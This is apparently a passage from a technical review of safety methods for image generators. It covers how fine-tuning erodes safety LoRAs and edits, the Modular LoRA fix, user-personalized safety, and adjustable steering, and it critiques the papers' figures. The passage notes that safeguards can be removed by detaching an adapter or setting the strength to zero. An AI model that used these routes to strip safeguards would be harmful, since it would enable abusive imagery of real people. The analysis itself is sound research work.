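| SDD, all weights | 4.3% | 14.8% | 21.8% | 37.8% |
| SDD, LoRA | 3.7% | 21.3% | 27.5% | 38.5% |
| SDD, LoRA detached | 3.7% | 1.5% | 1.5% | 2.3% |

Without the remedy, nudity became more common in every case, and with SDD's LoRA it became about ten times as common after training on Danbooru. The same training made the model without safety training slightly less explicit, so the drawings themselves do not explain the rise. NudeNet sometimes mistakes balls or fruit for breasts, and Kim and colleagues warn against reading much into small differences, but most of these are large. (One figure is uncertain: the paper's results for individual prompt sets average 27.8%, not 25.3%, for ESD's LoRA after Danbooru.)

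The loss of safety also depends on the training method. In a separate test with ESD, the team trained all the weights for safety and then added a Pokémon LoRA, and the share of unsafe images stayed at about 9%. When the team used LoRAs for both stages, the share rose from 3.9% to 20.0%. A small training set does not prevent the problem. With very few images, nudity returned early, then became rarer as the model overfitted to them.

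Kim and colleagues also fine-tuned FLUX.1 [dev], a much stronger generator from 2024. When they asked for a portrait signed by the artist, 3% of the original model's pictures had a signature. After 2,000 steps of fine-tuning on Pokémon images, none of which contain signatures, 25% did. Nudity also became more explicit, though the paper shows only selected examples. Black Forest Labs has not published how it trained this model to be safe, so it is unclear which safeguard failed, or whether a safeguard was the reason the original model rarely drew signatures.

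One of the team's most serious observations is that fine-tuning a safety-trained model on photographs of a particular person's face could lead it to produce nude images of that person. The team gave no figures and withheld these results for ethical reasons.

### A safety LoRA that comes off during fine-tuning

In the usual procedure, the user's new weights are trained with the safety weights in place:

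W′ = W₀ + ΔW_safe + ΔW_ft

Kim and colleagues argue that a LoRA trained to add a new style to a model with a safety LoRA also partly learns the reverse of the safety LoRA. As a simplified illustration, suppose the style LoRA equals the new style minus a fraction k of the safety LoRA. The model with both LoRAs then keeps only a fraction 1 − k of its safety training. Adding the style LoRA to the base model without the safety LoRA should make the base model's images even more explicit than before.

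The team found some evidence of this with a LoRA trained on five photographs of sneakers while the safety LoRA was in place. When they added the sneaker LoRA to the base model and used an explicit prompt, 62% of the images were harmful, compared with 32% for a LoRA trained on the same photographs without the safety LoRA. The test used only one prompt, but the explanation also fits what happened during fine-tuning on Pokémon, when nudity returned before the model had learned the cartoon style. Moving the weights back towards the base model is probably a quick way to fit ordinary pictures.

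The remedy, called Modular LoRA, avoids this by changing the order of the steps:

1. The developer trains the safety principles into a LoRA and leaves the base model's weights unchanged.
2. Before fine-tuning, the user or the developer removes the safety LoRA and trains the new LoRA, ΔW*_ft, on the base model alone.
3. For use, they add both LoRAs to the base model: W* = W₀ + ΔW_safe + ΔW*_ft.

The new LoRA has no safety training to reverse. After fine-tuning, an average of 6.1% of images contained nudity with ESD and 1.8% with SDD, compared with 17.1% and 29.1% when the safety LoRA stayed attached during fine-tuning. The model learned new subjects about equally well either way. Before any later fine-tuning, ESD's FID was almost the same whether the team trained a LoRA (17.95) or all the weights (17.97), compared with 16.54 for the base model. A removable safeguard therefore need not reduce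 image quality more than one trained into all the weights.

The remedy worked less well for harmful content in general. On prompts for such content, the classifier Q16 flagged 82.0% of the base model's images and 41.4% of those from the model with ESD's LoRA. The average was 66.6% after fine-tuning with the LoRA attached and 48.7% after fine-tuning with it detached.

Modular LoRA works only if someone puts the safety LoRA back. A company that fine-tunes models for its customers can do this itself without giving them the base model. With an openly released generator, users need the unsafe base model for step 2 and must choose to carry out step 3. If they forget step 3, or skip it because they prefer the results without it, their model has no safety training. Kim and colleagues exclude malicious users from the paper's scope and call the method an intermediate solution.

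### Whether direct edits last longer

In *How Robust is Model Editing after Fine-Tuning?*, He, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested safeguards made with UCE by removing unsafe concepts from Stable Diffusion v1.4 and FLUX.1-schnell and then fine-tuning the models on 1,220 Naruto images. They left SDXL out of this test because UCE often reduced its pictures to noise.

People judged the images because automated detectors often miss harmful content. Human judging kept the sample small, with one image for each of 50 prompts from I2P. DoRA in the table is a variant of LoRA.

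| Model | Safe | Unsafe | Undecided | Blacked out by filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion v1.4 | 28 | 10 | 4 | 8 |
| Edited | 36 | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| Edited, then all weights fine-tuned | 39 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| Edited, then LoRA | 31 | 11 | 4 | 4 |
| Edited, then DoRA | 42 | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| FLUX.1-schnell | 37 | 11 | 2 | 0 |
| Edited | 43 | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| Edited, then fine-tuned | 40 | 7 | 3 | 0 |

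He and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning weakens the safety edit, but the runtime filter makes the Stable Diffusion results hard to interpret. The filter blacked out seven of the edited model's images, so nobody could judge whether they were unsafe. If all seven were, the edited model had nine unsafe images before fine-tuning, compared with eight after training all the weights, five after DoRA and 15 after LoRA. By this count, only LoRA clearly weakened the edit.

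The filter blacked out no images from FLUX.1-schnell, but the model's rise from three unsafe images to seven could easily be chance. The paper does not name the fine-tuning method for this model, and its counts do not add up. It reports that 12 of the 43 safe images lost that label, which would leave at most 38 of the 50 safe after fine-tuning, but the table has 40.

The team also tested whether UCE's correction of gender stereotypes lasts, using six professions and 30 images for each. The paper defines its score as 0 for a perfect balance and 1 for only one gender. For teachers, the score fell from 0.53 to 0.24 after LoRA fine-tuning. By this definition that is an improvement, but He and colleagues call it the largest degradation. Their description would make sense if the values were the share of one gender, with 0.5 as a perfect balance. The results show that fine-tuning changes the gender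 proportions, but the direction of the change is uncertain.

A safety edit may keep lowering prompt fidelity after fine-tuning has removed its protection. Before fine-tuning, the edit lowered CLIPScore (times 100) on Stable Diffusion v1.4 by only 0.1. After fine-tuning, the edited model scored 0.4 to 3.5 points lower than an unedited model fine-tuned the same way, depending on the fine-tuning method. These are single training runs, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but the edited model scored lower with all four methods.

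He and colleagues recommend reapplying safety edits after fine-tuning. This is quick with UCE, but methods that need hours of training would be harder to repeat, and most users who only want a new drawing style would probably not know to do this.

### Principles that depend on the user

A developer that decides a rule was too strict has to prepare new examples and train the model again, and copies that people have already downloaded keep the old rule. Applying the same rule to everyone may also suit some users badly. *Personalized Safety Alignment for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Lei, Bai and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a medical teacher who needs accurate anatomy and a parent who wants much stricter protection for a child.

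Personalized Safety Alignment (PSA) gives the generator a description of the user along with the prompt. To train it, its developers invented 1,000 users, each with an age, gender, religion and state of health. GPT-4.1-mini then inferred which of seven kinds of content each user would accept, including violence, sexuality and propaganda. Another language model turned each profile into a vector of 4,096 numbers.

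The denoiser's original weights stay frozen. In each cross-attention layer, a trained adapter adds a second set of keys and values, computed from the profile:

Z′ = softmax(Q K_pᵀ / √d) V_p + softmax(Q K_uᵀ / √d) V_u

Q comes from the regions of the picture, K_p and V_p from the prompt, and K_u and V_u from the user's profile; d is the length of the key vectors. The adapter learns from pairs of safe and unsafe images with the Diffusion-DPO loss. The unsafe image is labelled as preferred only if the prompt is unsafe and the user accepts that kind of content. In all other cases, including all harmless prompts, the safe image is preferred.

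Lei and colleagues tested the method with five profiles. The most permissive is for a 35-year-old man who rejects only non-consensual content, and the strictest is for a five-year-old girl and bans all seven categories. They measured human preference (HPSv2.1) and CLIPScore on harmless COCO captions, and the results below are for SDXL.

| Model | Unsafe images, I2P | Unsafe images, CoProV2 | HPSv2.1 | CLIPScore × 100 |
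|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 31.2% | 48.2% | 0.284 | 36.0 |
| AlignGuard | 29.6% | 44.8% | 0.261 | 36.1 |
| PSA, most permissive profile | 18.3% | 28.5% | 0.302 | 36.4 |
| PSA, middle profile | 12.1% | 21.4% | 0.301 | 35.9 |
| PSA, strictest profile | 5.1% | 10.5% | 0.287 | 34.3 |

Lei and colleagues claim that uniform suppression lowers image quality and that relaxing it for permissive users restores quality. Their comparison with AlignGuard only weakly supports this. PSA's permissive profile produced better images than AlignGuard but also fewer unsafe ones, so looser rules can't be the reason. A likelier cause is the training images, which came from FLUX.1 [dev], a stronger generator than SDXL. AlignGuard may also have done unusually badly because Lei and colleagues retrained it on their own dataset. In the original AlignGuard paper, only 8% of the images it produced on SDXL from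 I2P prompts were unsafe.

Comparing profiles gives better evidence, because the weights stay the same and only the profile changes. From the most permissive profile to the strictest, CLIPScore on harmless captions fell by about two points, and the human-preference score also fell. Users who need little protection would therefore lose some quality if everyone had the strictest setting. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, however, most of the drop occurred even with the permissive profile, which lowered CLIPScore from 33.4 to 32.0, compared with 31.5 for the strictest.

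PSA followed individual preferences only moderately well. An image passed if it contained nothing the user had banned and showed any accepted content the prompt requested. On SDXL, 68% of images passed for users in the training data and 65% for new users. The best alternative, in which a language model rewrote the prompt for each user before AlignGuard generated the image, reached 57% and 54%. GPT-4.1-mini judged the images, although it had also inferred the preferences. It agreed with human experts in 84% of 120 cases. Lei and colleagues acknowledge that real people may have less consistent preferences than the invented users.

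### The case for one standard

The person at risk is often someone other than the user. An image that humiliates a classmate hurts the classmate, however tolerant the user is of such images. Profiles make most sense for content that might upset the person who requests it, such as gore in a horror scene, and least for content that could hurt someone else.

Personal settings are also easy to misuse, since a child could choose an adult's profile. They make testing harder because a good result for one profile may not hold for another. For users who accept violence, PSA trains the adapter on pairs that favor violent images, so a mistake in a profile could weaken protection against violence for a user who needs it. One fixed standard would apply equally to everyone, and outsiders could test it once for each version of the model.

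Lei and colleagues accept part of this argument. They left illegal content, copyright infringement and political content out of the personal settings, and they recommend a "Universal Safety Floor", which no profile could lower, for clearly harmful material such as child sexual abuse images. They have not built or tested this floor, so their results cover only the adjustable settings.

They also warn that inferring preferences from someone's religion or health could lead to stereotyping, and suggest letting users choose their own settings. Their experiments support that advice. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, an adapter given only the lists of accepted and banned categories passed in 51% of cases, compared with 38% for one given only the personal details. Using both raised the share to 64% but lowered CLIPScore from 33.6 to 32.2.

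### Safety with an adjustable strength

A simpler alternative is to use the same safety principles for everyone and let the operator choose how strongly to apply them, as with the constitutional adapters for language models. Poppi, Cappelletti and colleagues did this on several newer generators without changing their weights (*Do Models Share Safety Representations?*, 2026).

They started with a language model and 1,000 pairs of safe and unsafe prompts. The average difference between the model's internal vectors for each safe prompt and its unsafe partner gives a safety direction. To use it in an image generator, they needed to know how the language model's vectors correspond to those of the generator's text encoder. They learned this mapping from 27,000 harmless texts, so the generator's encoder never had to process unsafe ones. At runtime, the method adds the mapped direction v to every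 vector in the encoded prompt:

ĥ = h + α · v

The operator sets the strength α, and α = 0 leaves the generator unchanged. The table compares two mappings learned for Llama 3.1: a rotation, which preserves the shape of the original space as far as possible, and a flexible linear mapping, which can also stretch it. It reports the share of unsafe images on I2P prompts and CLIPScore on 5,000 harmless captions, with α set to 3 for Z-Image-Turbo and 5 for the other generators.

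| Generator | Unsafe images, original | Linear | Rotation | CLIPScore × 100, original | Linear | Rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-schnell | 30.7% | 11.0% | 3.8% | 31.9 | 30.6 | 30.8 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 28.6% | 12.4% | 3.5% | 30.9 | 29.7 | 28.4 |
| Qwen-Image | 38.4% | 17.1% | 8.7% | 33.2 | 31.9 | 29.7 |
| Z-Image-Turbo | 30.4% | 10.5% | 0.2% | 31.9 | 28.7 | 24.9 |

FLUX.1-schnell and Z-Image-Turbo start with almost the same values, and the linear mapping makes them about equally safe. But Z-Image-Turbo loses 3.2 points of CLIPScore, while FLUX.1-schnell loses only 1.3. With the rotation, Z-Image-Turbo loses 7.0 points and its FID rises from 31.7 to 73.5, while FLUX.1-schnell loses 1.1 points. A setting that works well on one generator can therefore seriously degrade the output of another.

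Poppi and colleagues do not explain the difference. One possible reason is that they steered only one of FLUX's two text encoders, so the other still passes on the original prompt. Z-Image-Turbo also seems sensitive to any change in its embeddings. Adding a random direction lowered its unsafe share to 17.1% and its CLIPScore to 27.4, while FLUX.1-schnell hardly changed. Some of the apparent safety on Z-Image-Turbo therefore probably comes from following prompts less well.

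The team also calculated a separate direction for each of six categories of harm, which would let an operator suppress sexual content strongly and violence only a little. On FLUX.1-schnell, using only the directions relevant to each prompt produced fewer unsafe images than using one general direction, at a similar CLIPScore. For this test, the researchers took the relevant categories from I2P's labels. In ordinary use, the system would have to predict them or apply all the directions.

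Adjustable methods are easy to revise, but they lose the main advantage of training the principles into the weights, which is that every copy of the model includes the principles. Anyone who runs the generator on their own computer can set α to zero or leave out PSA's adapter, just as they can switch off a filter. Poppi and colleagues mention that someone could selectively disable such directions, and they treat the directions as one part of a broader safety system.

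A developer could combine the two approaches by training a small set of universal rules into the weights and leaving the rest adjustable. Later fine-tuning could still weaken the universal rules. Putting them in a detachable LoRA protects them but makes them as easy to leave out as the adjustable ones.
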